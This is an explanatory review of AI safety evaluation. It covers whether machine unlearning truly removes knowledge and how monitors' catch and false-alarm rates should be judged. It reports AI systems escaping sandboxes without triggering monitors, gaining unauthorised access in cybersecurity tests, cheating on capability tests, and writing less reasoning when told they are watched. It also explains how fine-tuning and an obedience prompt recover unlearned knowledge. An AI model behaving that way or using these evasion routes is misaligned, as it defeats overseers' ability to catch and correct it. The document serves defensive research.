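Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers apply the term "machine unlearning" to too many goals and should keep it for one, retraining equivalence. Call the training data D and the part the model should forget F. Training involves chance, such as random starting values for the parameters, so training on the remaining data, D \ F, could produce many slightly different models. A method achieves exact retraining equivalence if the models it produces follow the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch on D \ F. The approximate version requires

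distance(unlearned models, retrained models) ≤ τ,

where the distance can compare either parameters or behaviour, and τ is a tolerance. Someone still has to choose τ, so even a perfect reference doesn't supply a pass mark.

Suppression aims instead to stop a model from showing what it knows. A developer can make the model's right answers less probable, scramble its internal activity on certain topics, or train it to say "I don't know". A suppressed model can score lower than a retrained one on questions about F and be further from retraining equivalence as a result. The retrained model will get some of those questions partly right from general knowledge, while a model that refuses them all scores zero.

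Yoon and colleagues give the example of a company that trains a model, without permission, on mathematical solutions written by another firm's model. If the company were ordered to unlearn the solutions, it could make its model refuse those particular problems. The model might still be better at mathematics in general than it would have been without them. Retraining equivalence requires the model to lose that advantage too.

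The four best-known benchmarks differ in how far they test for this.

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Use of a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Invented authors | Main comparison |
| MUSE | News articles and books | Privacy leakage only |
| RWKU | Facts about 200 famous people | None |
| WMDP | Hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking | None |

TOFU compares the probabilities that the unlearned and retrained models assign to correct answers relative to wrong ones, then tests whether the difference is statistically significant. Yoon and colleagues point out that some later papers use TOFU without the retrained model and count unlearning as successful when the right answers disappear. MUSE uses a retrained model to check whether an attacker can tell which texts were in the training data, but for memorised passages and facts it treats less overlap with the original as better.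 WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a multiple-choice test on which lower accuracy counts as success. It doesn't correspond to any particular part of the training data, so it can measure whether a capability is suppressed, but not whether the model matches a retrained one.

### What a short fine-tune brings back

Suppose a model scores 65% on a four-option test of dangerous biology, where guessing would score 25%. Method A lowers the score to 35% and method B lowers it to 28%, so B looks clearly better, leaving the model 3 points above chance rather than 10. After brief fine-tuning on related material, however, the score returns to 62% with A and 61% with B. In this hypothetical case, the clearly better method removed almost none of the knowledge. B's advantage is an artefact if attackers can fine-tune the model, but it may be real if they can only type questions.

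Deeb and Roger (2024) designed the test in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* to rule out the possibility that fine-tuning had taught the model the facts afresh. They used facts that cannot be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated twentieth-century events. After applying an unlearning method to all the facts, they fine-tuned the model on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. If the model could answer the held-out questions, the answers must still have been in its parameters. As a control, they ran the same fine-tuning on randomly generated birthdays that a model had never learned, and its accuracy on the held-out ones reached only 31.2%.

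Their measure is the recovery rate:

accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning.

For knowledge from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88% for every method tested, including RMU, then among the strongest, which scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text. Even when the unlearning was severe enough to ruin the model's general abilities, fine-tuning still brought back most of the forgotten facts.

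The recovery rate is itself a relative measure, and guessing inflates it. If the original model scores 65%, a model that knows nothing and guesses scores 25%, which is a recovery rate of 38%. A recovery rate of 88% then means a score of 57%, which is 32 of the original model's 40 points above chance, or 80% of its knowledge.

The result was quite different for birthdays that Deeb and Roger had first taught the model by fine-tuning. For two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, not far above what guessing would give. TOFU also adds its invented authors by fine-tuning, which makes it practical to retrain a reference model, but it also means that TOFU tests the kind of knowledge that may be easiest to remove.

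Other work from 2024 supported the same conclusion. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2024) tested small-scale fine-tuning attacks. The human jailbreakers who recovered hazardous biology knowledge did so from a model treated with RMU, which had resisted many automated attacks.

### Newer methods

Later audits found that recovering unlearned knowledge doesn't always require fine-tuning. In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a Llama 3 model they had trained to deny knowledge of 30 famous people. The training lowered the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.794 to 0.456 on a scale from 0 to 1, but an instruction to play an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" raised it to 0.805. After unlearning with a method called negative preference optimisation, the overlap was 0.869,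 higher than before unlearning.

The audit also showed that no single attack is enough. Against a model treated with gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the forgotten material, the obedience instruction lowered the score from 0.274 to 0.157. Altering the model's internal activity raised it to 0.538.

Methods from 2026 do better, but mostly in comparison with one another. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its method achieved a combined score of 0.970 on one TOFU task, against 0.828 for the closest rival, PDU, and at most 0.640 for six others. Both BLADE and PDU deteriorated after one pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten material. Some of that deterioration may be new learning, since the material contains the answers. Giving the same fine-tuning to a model retrained without the material would show how much.

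*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares its method, DareU, with older methods and a retrained model. DareU relearned the forgotten authors more slowly than several older methods did, but it resisted relearning less than the retrained model did. Comparing DareU only with the older methods would not have shown this shortfall.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes that unlearned knowledge returns so easily because most methods change the dominant directions in a model's internal representations, which fine-tuning readily restores. Its method changes the minor directions instead, and it outperformed existing methods on the biology and hacking parts of WMDP.

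An attacker may not need dangerous material to restore knowledge that a model has unlearned. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data that contains none of the target facts tends to bring them back. A customer who fine-tunes such a model for ordinary office work could therefore undo the unlearning by accident.

### Never learning it

When knowledge is hard to remove from a model, a developer can try to keep it out of the training data instead. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The stronger of their two filters discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training set. For part of the data, the other filter used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that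 the blocklist would have removed. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The main comparison was with circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model to disrupt its processing of harmful material. On multiple-choice questions with no tampering, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering. But after fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia text, circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models showed no more harmful knowledge than before. The first test alone would have favoured the wrong method for a model with downloadable weights.

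The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times as much as the rival safeguards withstood. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not very much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics cards, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per card. They expect the training material to be a bigger obstacle than the computation, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. It is not known how good the material has to be.

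They also found that the usual floor of 25% was too low, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. O'Brien and colleagues had trained their unfiltered model only until it passed 50%, so on the original test it barely beat a strategy that requires no knowledge of biology. The researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, and also tested the models without showing them the options together.

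Filtering individual tokens from training data can be more precise than filtering whole documents. Rathi and Radford tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on two medical exams. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

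A 7,000-fold slowdown is a ratio, so it doesn't by itself show that a model is safe. If the same factor applied to a model trained with 10^25 operations, the model would predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 1.4 × 10^21. Whether that is safe depends on what the unfiltered model can do. The factor grew with model size in the experiments, so it might be larger for a model trained with 10^25 operations, but nobody has measured it at that scale.

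The advantage over unlearning also depends on the set-up. Compared with RMU, restoring the medical ability of the 1.8-billion-parameter models took an attacker 13 times as much fine-tuning data after token removal and 1.5 times as much after document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues had found a more than tenfold advantage for document filtering, but they tested a different subject, used larger models and compared filtering with other methods.

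Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs, is an approach that needs less compute. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs matched almost perfectly. When both were fine-tuned on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A fresh network that had never learned Korean, trained to imitate the same English-only model, learned it about as slowly as the English-only model did. Matching outputs had therefore left knowledge of Korean in the bilingual model's parameters.

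A developer can therefore unlearn first and then distil the result into a new network. To save computation, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old network with random noise and repairing it by distillation. In their language and arithmetic tests, the strongest version matched the robustness of perfect data filtering with 60% to 80% of the computation. On WMDP, the method made two existing unlearning techniques more robust but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by about 5 points. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled on too little data in that experiment.

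### Telling two models apart

Brimhall, Mathew and colleagues (2025), in *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?*, propose replacing scores with a test borrowed from cryptography. An adversary chooses the training data, receives the model trained on it, and chooses what the model should forget. A challenger then prepares one model by unlearning and another by retraining without that data, and hands over both in random order. The adversary has to say which is which. A method passes if every efficient adversary is right with probability less than

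1/2 + negl(λ),

where λ is a security parameter and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one over any power of λ. In other words, no practical test does noticeably better than a coin toss. In the white-box version the adversary sees the models' parameters, and in the black-box version it can only query them.

Brimhall and colleagues tried this on four unlearning methods for small image classifiers. Their tests identified the unlearned model more than 60% of the time when it had to forget randomly chosen pictures, regardless of how many, and every time when it had to forget a whole category. One clue was that unlearned models still behaved too much like the original. Another was that several methods had pushed a standard privacy score too low, a mistake that a benchmark would reward if it treated lower scores as better. The models these methods produced seemed less familiar with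 the forgotten pictures than a model that had never seen them.

One reason the standard is hard to meet is that an adversary can identify the unlearned model if the unlearning method involves no randomness. The adversary runs the method on the original model and checks which of the two models matches the result exactly. The retrained model will almost never match, because ordinary neural-network training is random. Several published methods fail the standard for this reason alone, regardless of their scores.

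Second, differential privacy, the obvious source of randomness, makes the model useless. It adds noise so that no single record has much effect on the output. If a developer passes the black-box test by adding noise to a model's answers without changing the model, those answers must look like the answers of a model that has learned nothing, because the test has to work for any forget set, including the entire training set. Brimhall and colleagues proved this for noise added to answers, and they note that noise added during training may not have the same effect.

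Indistinguishability suits the claim that a model has deleted someone's data, but it is stricter than safety requires. It assumes an adversary who has the original model, which a real attacker may not. A method could also fail because it leaves a signature in the parameters, even if no dangerous knowledge remains. But the black-box version can be too weak for a model that people can download. The outputs of Lee and colleagues' bilingual model matched those of its reference almost perfectly, yet the model still relearned Korean quickly.

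### When the retrained model is dangerous too

For private data, retraining equivalence is close to the right standard. Someone who asks a company to delete her records wants to remove their influence on the model. If a newspaper has printed a fact from those records and the company is allowed to train on the newspaper, a model retrained without the records could still state that fact. Yoon and colleagues accept that a correctly unlearned model should be able to state it too.

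Dangerous knowledge is a problem wherever the model got it. A retrained model may have learned the same thing from another document or worked it out from related science. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from scraps of French in English documents. They also acknowledge that some text contributes to a capability without containing the knowledge their filter looks for. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether unsafe capabilities can emerge in practice from data that has passed a filter. It also expresses doubt about how far filtering can help with hacking, where attack and defence require overlapping knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more positive about filtering broad domains of knowledge, which seems to work better than filtering against narrower behaviours.

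A more capable model can presumably infer more from the same harmless material, which would make filtering less effective as models improve. Rathi and Radford found the opposite trend, but their largest model was tiny by current standards, so the trend may not hold for frontier models.

A model can also use dangerous information without having learned it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models performed well on questions about biological threats when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages. An agent that can search the web may find such passages itself, though the researchers point out that its user could too.

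Retraining equivalence is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. If the highest acceptable score for some use is 30% on a test of hazardous knowledge and the retrained model scores 45%, an unlearned model that matches it still fails. A model that reliably refuses to answer might pass, even though it is nothing like the retrained one.

That second possibility is the best case for suppression. Yoon and colleagues agree that not answering is often enough when the only goal is to control what a model outputs, and Deeb and Roger concede that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach. If people can use a model only through its developer's service, they can't run the fine-tuning attacks that defeat most unlearning, so suppression only has to stop prompts from getting the knowledge out. Deeb and Roger prefer removal partly because resistance to jailbreaks is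 so hard to measure that researchers tend to overestimate it. The obedience prompt in Chen and colleagues' audit shows how little prompting it can take to get suppressed knowledge out.

The argument for suppression also fails if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model, publishes the weights or has them stolen. A filtered model can still read material it never learned, and a developer who keeps control of the weights can make use of this. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting such a model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted researchers only, so that everyone else gets a model that doesn't know the material.

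## Monitoring and detection

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor what users ask and how the model responds. Many monitors are language models. Others are probes, small classifiers trained on the monitored model's internal activity, which cost much less to run. A monitor's alarm can trigger an automatic block or a human review, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in its *Technical primer* (2026).

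### Scores and thresholds

A monitor typically gives each case a score and flags the case if the score reaches a threshold. The catch rate, or true positive rate, is the share of bad cases it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The monitor's operating point is the pair of rates at the threshold the developer uses.

Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance across all thresholds as the area under the curve of catch rate against false positive rate. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The measure makes it easy to compare monitors without choosing a threshold, but a monitor in use needs one.

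A monitor with a larger area under the ROC curve can catch fewer bad cases when few false alarms are allowed. Suppose monitor A scores every bad case above 99% of harmless cases and below the other 1%, which gives it an area of 0.99. Monitor B scores 90% of bad cases above every harmless case and ranks the remaining bad cases randomly among the harmless ones, so its area is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If the developer can flag at most 0.5% of harmless cases, A catches no bad cases, while B catches 90% of them with no false alarms.

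A detector with a nearly perfect area under the ROC curve can still be hard to use at a particular threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) cites a 2025 deception probe whose area was above 0.998 on one model. At a threshold that flagged 1% of the control responses, the probe missed 4% of the deceptive responses in one dataset. Whether those error rates are low enough for practical use depends on how many harmless responses there are for every deceptive one.

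### Ten harmful actions in a million

Suppose AI agents take a million actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions at a 1% false positive rate. It raises 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. The share of alarms that are real is called precision. If π is the share of actions that are harmful, t the catch rate and f the false positive rate, then

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

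| Catch rate | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,112 |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 90% | 0.5% | 9 | 5,000 | 1 in 557 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 1 in 12 |
| 90% | 0.0009% | 9 | 9 | 1 in 2 |

Suppose 1 in 100,000 actions is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions with a 1% false positive rate. Halving the false positive rate would double precision, which would look impressive in an abstract, but only about 1 alarm in 560 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall more than a thousandfold from 1%. Catching every harmful action instead of 90% would hardly change precision.

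The acceptable false positive rate depends on how many alarms reviewers can check. If a monitor screens a million actions a day and raises 10,000 alarms that each take five minutes to check, the company needs 833 hours of review a day, or about 104 people working eight-hour days. A company with five reviewers can check only 480 alarms a day, so it needs a false positive rate just under 0.05%. The company can calculate this absolute threshold without comparing its monitor to any other. If its traffic grows tenfold and it hires no more reviewers, the maximum acceptable rate falls to less than 0.005%.

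The catch rate also needs a minimum, which depends on how much harm a missed case could do. The monitor in the example misses one harmful action a day. If the typical harm is a deleted test file, the company can tolerate that, and paying reviewers might not be worthwhile. At $60 an hour, checking 10,000 alarms costs $50,000, or about $5,600 for each harmful action caught. But if a harmful action could leak every customer's records, 365 misses a year would be intolerable. A company willing to accept one miss a year, out of 3,650 harmful actions, needs a catch rate of 99.97%.

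Developers can reduce the reviewers' work by adding a second monitor that checks only what the first one flags. If each monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, about 100 false alarms and 8 true ones remain. About 1 alarm in 13 is then real, but the two monitors together miss almost one more harmful action than the first would alone. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because a harmless action that looks suspicious will often trigger both monitors.

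In 2026, Anthropic had to search for rare cases on a much larger scale after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious, so one in 2.3 million of the selected transcripts contained a serious incident. Many of the rest may well have involved internet access, so they are not necessarily false positives of the first scan. At five minutes per transcript, human review of the 9.2 million would have taken some 767,000 hours.

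The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four out of four is compatible with a true catch rate as low as 47% at 95% confidence. An earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found only three incidents because Anthropic's method of choosing transcripts had left out the set containing the fourth. A monitor's catch rate on a test set does not account for harmful cases that never reach the monitor.

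### Published operating points

Google DeepMind researchers developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports error rates on each type of test data. The table compares a simple probe that averages over the whole prompt, the probe the researchers selected for further experiments, and Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a monitor.

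| Error | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
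| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| Weighted error over all tests | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The selected probe has less than half the weighted error of the simple one and does much better on long attacks. It still misses a quarter of multi-turn attacks and over 40% of attacks that another model has rewritten as stories. Its false-positive rate on ordinary short prompts is 0.7%, so it would wrongly flag 7,000 of every million.

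The weighted error doesn't show whether any of these rates is low enough. Kramár and colleagues count one percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic as heavily as ten points of missed attacks, because they want the monitor almost never to flag ordinary prompts. These weights determine how much of one error to accept in exchange for reducing the other, but they don't limit either, and the paper's main text includes no maximum.

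The test data only partly resembled real use. The ordinary short prompts were real coding requests, with personal information removed, from a different Google service than the one that supplied the training traffic. The researchers made the long prompts by adding whole code repositories to such requests. Security experts curated the short attacks, and the multi-turn attacks were synthetic. The false positive rate on short prompts is therefore better evidence about deployment than the miss rates. This imbalance is hard to avoid because a developer has plenty of ordinary traffic but few confirmed attacks.

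Kramár and colleagues also tested a two-stage monitor, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This monitor had a lower weighted error than either stage alone and cost roughly a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. These comparisons have large uncertainty, so the saving is better established than the reduction in error.

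In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic set the thresholds of its classifiers against universal jailbreaks to catch as many jailbreaks as possible while keeping false positives under fixed ceilings. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the false positive rate could be at most 5% for single-turn queries. For multi-turn WildChat conversations, the classifiers could raise the rate by at most 0.5 percentage points. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, they could raise it by at most 5 points.

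These are required levels, but only for false positives. The procedure takes the highest catch rate available under the ceilings, whether that is 99% or 60%, so it can't reject a classifier for missing too much. In a test on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, which is very close to real use, the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Because these classifiers block a reply instead of alerting a reviewer, false positives affect users directly, and there would be 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations.

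For a later version, the researchers measured refusals over the first week of deployment. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) calls the production system's refusal rates "acceptable", but it would be more useful to give the highest rate Anthropic would have accepted. Readers could then judge both the limit and how close the system came to it.

Catch rates are much harder to measure on realistic data. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them. According to the paper, researchers do not yet know how to show that synthetic attacks represent real ones.

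### When the monitored model changes

Even an operating point measured on the right data can become outdated. Shire and Kim studied what happens when a developer updates a model but keeps the old probe and threshold. They made 18 comparisons across 16 updates of public models, each starting from a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts. After the update, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

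The area under the curve changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons. The area depends only on how the monitor ranks cases, so it doesn't change if every score rises by the same amount. If harmless scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. An update that raises all scores by 1.3 standard deviations would then push about 15% of harmless cases over the threshold without changing the area.

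This failure takes little effort to repair. A developer can keep a set of harmless prompts, run them through the updated model and use the results to choose a new threshold. Doing this restored the intended false positive rate in all nine comparisons from the first phase of the study. But the developer has to notice the problem first. A check based on the area detected 1.9% of the cases in which the false positive rate had doubled or halved, while a check that estimated the rate directly detected 91.8%.

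A new threshold doesn't help if the new model's misbehaviour is harder to recognise. AISI uses "monitorability" to mean how well monitors can catch a particular AI system's misbehaviour, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The earlier *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight was likely to change. The technical report that followed, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), found that some of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening faster than AISI had anticipated.

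In one experiment, AISI asked models to leave a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor had access to a model's actions but not its reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped from the weakest sandbox without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of theirs, and a model newer than Mythos 5.2, whose developer AISI has not disclosed, did so in 32%. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off.

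The 45% excludes refusals, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, unnoticed escapes occurred in about 16% of all runs there. The rate of unnoticed escapes also depends on both how often the model escapes and how often the monitor misses an escape. A model that escaped three times as often would triple that rate even if the monitor caught the same share of escapes. In that case, a stronger sandbox might be a better remedy than a new monitor. The monitor did catch nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

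A monitor can therefore be better than its predecessor and still give less protection than the predecessor once did. The catch rates in this table are invented.

| | Last year's model | This year's model |
|---|---|---|
| Old monitor | 85% | 40% |
| New monitor | 90% | 55% |

The new monitor catches more harmful actions than the old one on both models, and its lead has grown from 5 percentage points to 15. But a developer that upgraded the model and the monitor together now catches only 55% of harmful actions, down from 85%. A paper that tested both monitors on this year's model would correctly report a large improvement, but it would not show that coverage had fallen.

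OpenAI researchers found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that monitors do better when they read a model's reasoning as well as its actions, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. Models that need to write less could therefore be harder to monitor. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing out any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. According to the Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网), Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also reported lower monitorability in their newest models.

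These results show what the models can do, which may differ from what they usually do. AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

### Early warning and deterrence

A monitor that misses most harmful actions can be worth running if the same misbehaviour keeps happening. If it catches each case with 30% probability, independently of the others, the chance that it catches at least one of ten is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. The developer can then investigate and fix the cause.

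The UK AI Security Institute has used a monitor in this way to find models cheating in its own capability tests. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, checked it against examples of cheating that people had found by hand, and treated its counts as lower bounds. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models the institute tested on cyber tasks cheated. Missed cases can't overturn that conclusion, because it requires only one genuine detection per model.

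Early warning also works better for common misbehaviour because a larger share of the alarms are real. If models cheat in 50 of 1,000 runs, a monitor with a 60% catch rate and a 1% false positive rate raises 30 true alarms and about 10 false ones. If there are only ten harmful actions in a million, the same monitor's alarm count is almost useless as a warning. The number of false alarms typically varies by about 100 by chance, while a tripling of harmful actions would raise the number of true alarms only from 6 to 18. Someone would have to examine the alarms one by one to notice the change.

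The 97% figure also assumes that misses are independent. If the monitor can't recognise a certain kind of harm, it will miss every case of it. The warning may come too late, too. The fourth incident Anthropic found dated from January 2026 but wasn't discovered until August. For a harm that happens once and can't be undone, a 30% catch rate means a 70% chance of missing it. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that a robot's mistakes can be irreversible and that its defences have very little time to act.

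AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. AISI sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse on its own.

Monitoring deters people only if they know about it and have something to lose. Someone who needs twenty attempts to jailbreak a model, each with an independent 10% chance of detection, has an 88% chance of getting caught at least once. A ban would then be a serious obstacle for a customer with a verified company account, but a minor one for somebody who can open a new account in a minute.

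It is less clear whether monitoring deters AI agents. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when researchers told them that a monitor was watching. The agents evidently responded to being told, but this does not show that they behaved better, and it leaves the monitor with less reasoning to check.

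## The case for relative results

Many researchers who publish a relative gain without setting an absolute bar would defend the practice, and some of their reasons are good. Perhaps the most natural is that safety methods, like most engineering, improve in small steps, so no single step has to reach the level a particular use requires if enough others follow it.

### Small steps over many years

This argument assumes that the gains are real, that later methods keep them, and that progress doesn't stall too early. Image classifiers provide a long record on which to test it. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 60,000 tiny colour pictures of ten kinds of object. An attacker tries to make a classifier give the wrong answer by changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, which people barely notice. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the classifier still gets right. The main defence,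 adversarial training, trains the classifier on pictures altered in this way.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests such classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and also records the results of any stronger attack.

| Year of publication | Best robust accuracy so far | Same model on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 94.78% |
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
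| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

Small steps, some of them less than a percentage point, added up here. The best model's error rate under attack fell from 56% to 26% in six years, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures also rose.

Progress has since slowed. In April 2026 the 2024 model still held first place, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found no model published after 2024 among the 98 on this part of the leaderboard. Papers outside the leaderboard report slightly higher scores. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song et al., 2025) reports 74.97% against AutoAttack with a different type of network. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports 76.4%, but on a test that Wang designed and on which the 2024 model scores 74.1%.

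Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who trained the record-holder, predicted in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that with larger models and more data, robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Even with unlimited data, reaching that level would take about 10^30 operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. People also get only about 90% of the attacked pictures right, because roughly one in ten no longer looks like the object on its label. Requiring 100% accuracy would therefore set an impossible standard. The forecast assumes the training methods of 2024, and the researchers call for better ones.

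The gains were real and accumulated, but the best listed classifier still gets only 74% of the attacked pictures right, on a problem much simpler than stopping the misuse of a language model. It is also unclear what use that score would be good enough for. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested three adversarially trained classifiers on pictures with heavy artificial fog. They got 22% to 39% right, while an ordinary classifier got 74%. Adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image corruption, but a carmaker that chose a vision system by its place on the leaderboard might get one that is worse in fog.

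Comparing robust models only with one another also hides any drawback they share. Bunzel found that papers on robustness rarely report how much a defence reduces ordinary accuracy. On average, the CIFAR-10 models were 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than undefended classifiers of the same or a similar design.

Anyone can follow the progress on CIFAR-10 because every entry reports a level on a common test. Ratios from separate papers are harder to combine. Suppose five papers each present a method that halves the attack success rate. If each method builds on the one before and keeps its gains, a rate of 60% falls to under 2%. If all five start from the same undefended model, each may only reduce the rate to 30%, and nobody knows what they would achieve together. The cumulative argument is therefore a good reason to publish small gains, and also to publish the levels.

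### Layers that fail together

Developers seldom rely on a single safeguard. If three layers each let through 10% of attacks and fail independently, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. No layer then has to be good enough alone, so researchers studying one layer might reasonably let whoever assembles the system decide how much protection is enough. But if the same attacks beat every layer, the three together still let through 10%.

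Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact share of attacks that get past two layers when both see the same input:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that the two layers let through on their own, and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If two layers each let through 10%, together they let through 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1.

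Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested pairs of safeguards on 560 actions by AI agents that a safeguard ought to block. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. Yang also paired one of the judges with 174 fixed rules that look for suspicious patterns in the text. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, more than the judge they replaced, but the rules and the remaining judge both missed only 1.3%, about what would be expected if their errors were independent.

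A layer can also improve without improving the system. Yang added a set of rules for cloud services, which cut the rule layer's misses from 13.9% to 11.1% of the actions, counting referrals to a human as misses. But alongside any three of four judges, the new rules caught nothing that the system would otherwise have missed. A paper on the new rules alone could truthfully report a 20% reduction in misses, even though the rules would not help a developer who already had the judges. By contrast, a crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the actions on its own, but for each trio of judges it caught two or three actions that the trio had let through.

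The actions Yang tested came from fixed collections, with no attacker adapting to the safeguards. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without such an attacker, the rules missed 53% of the actions in one collection, which covered areas such as cloud services that the standard rules did not target.

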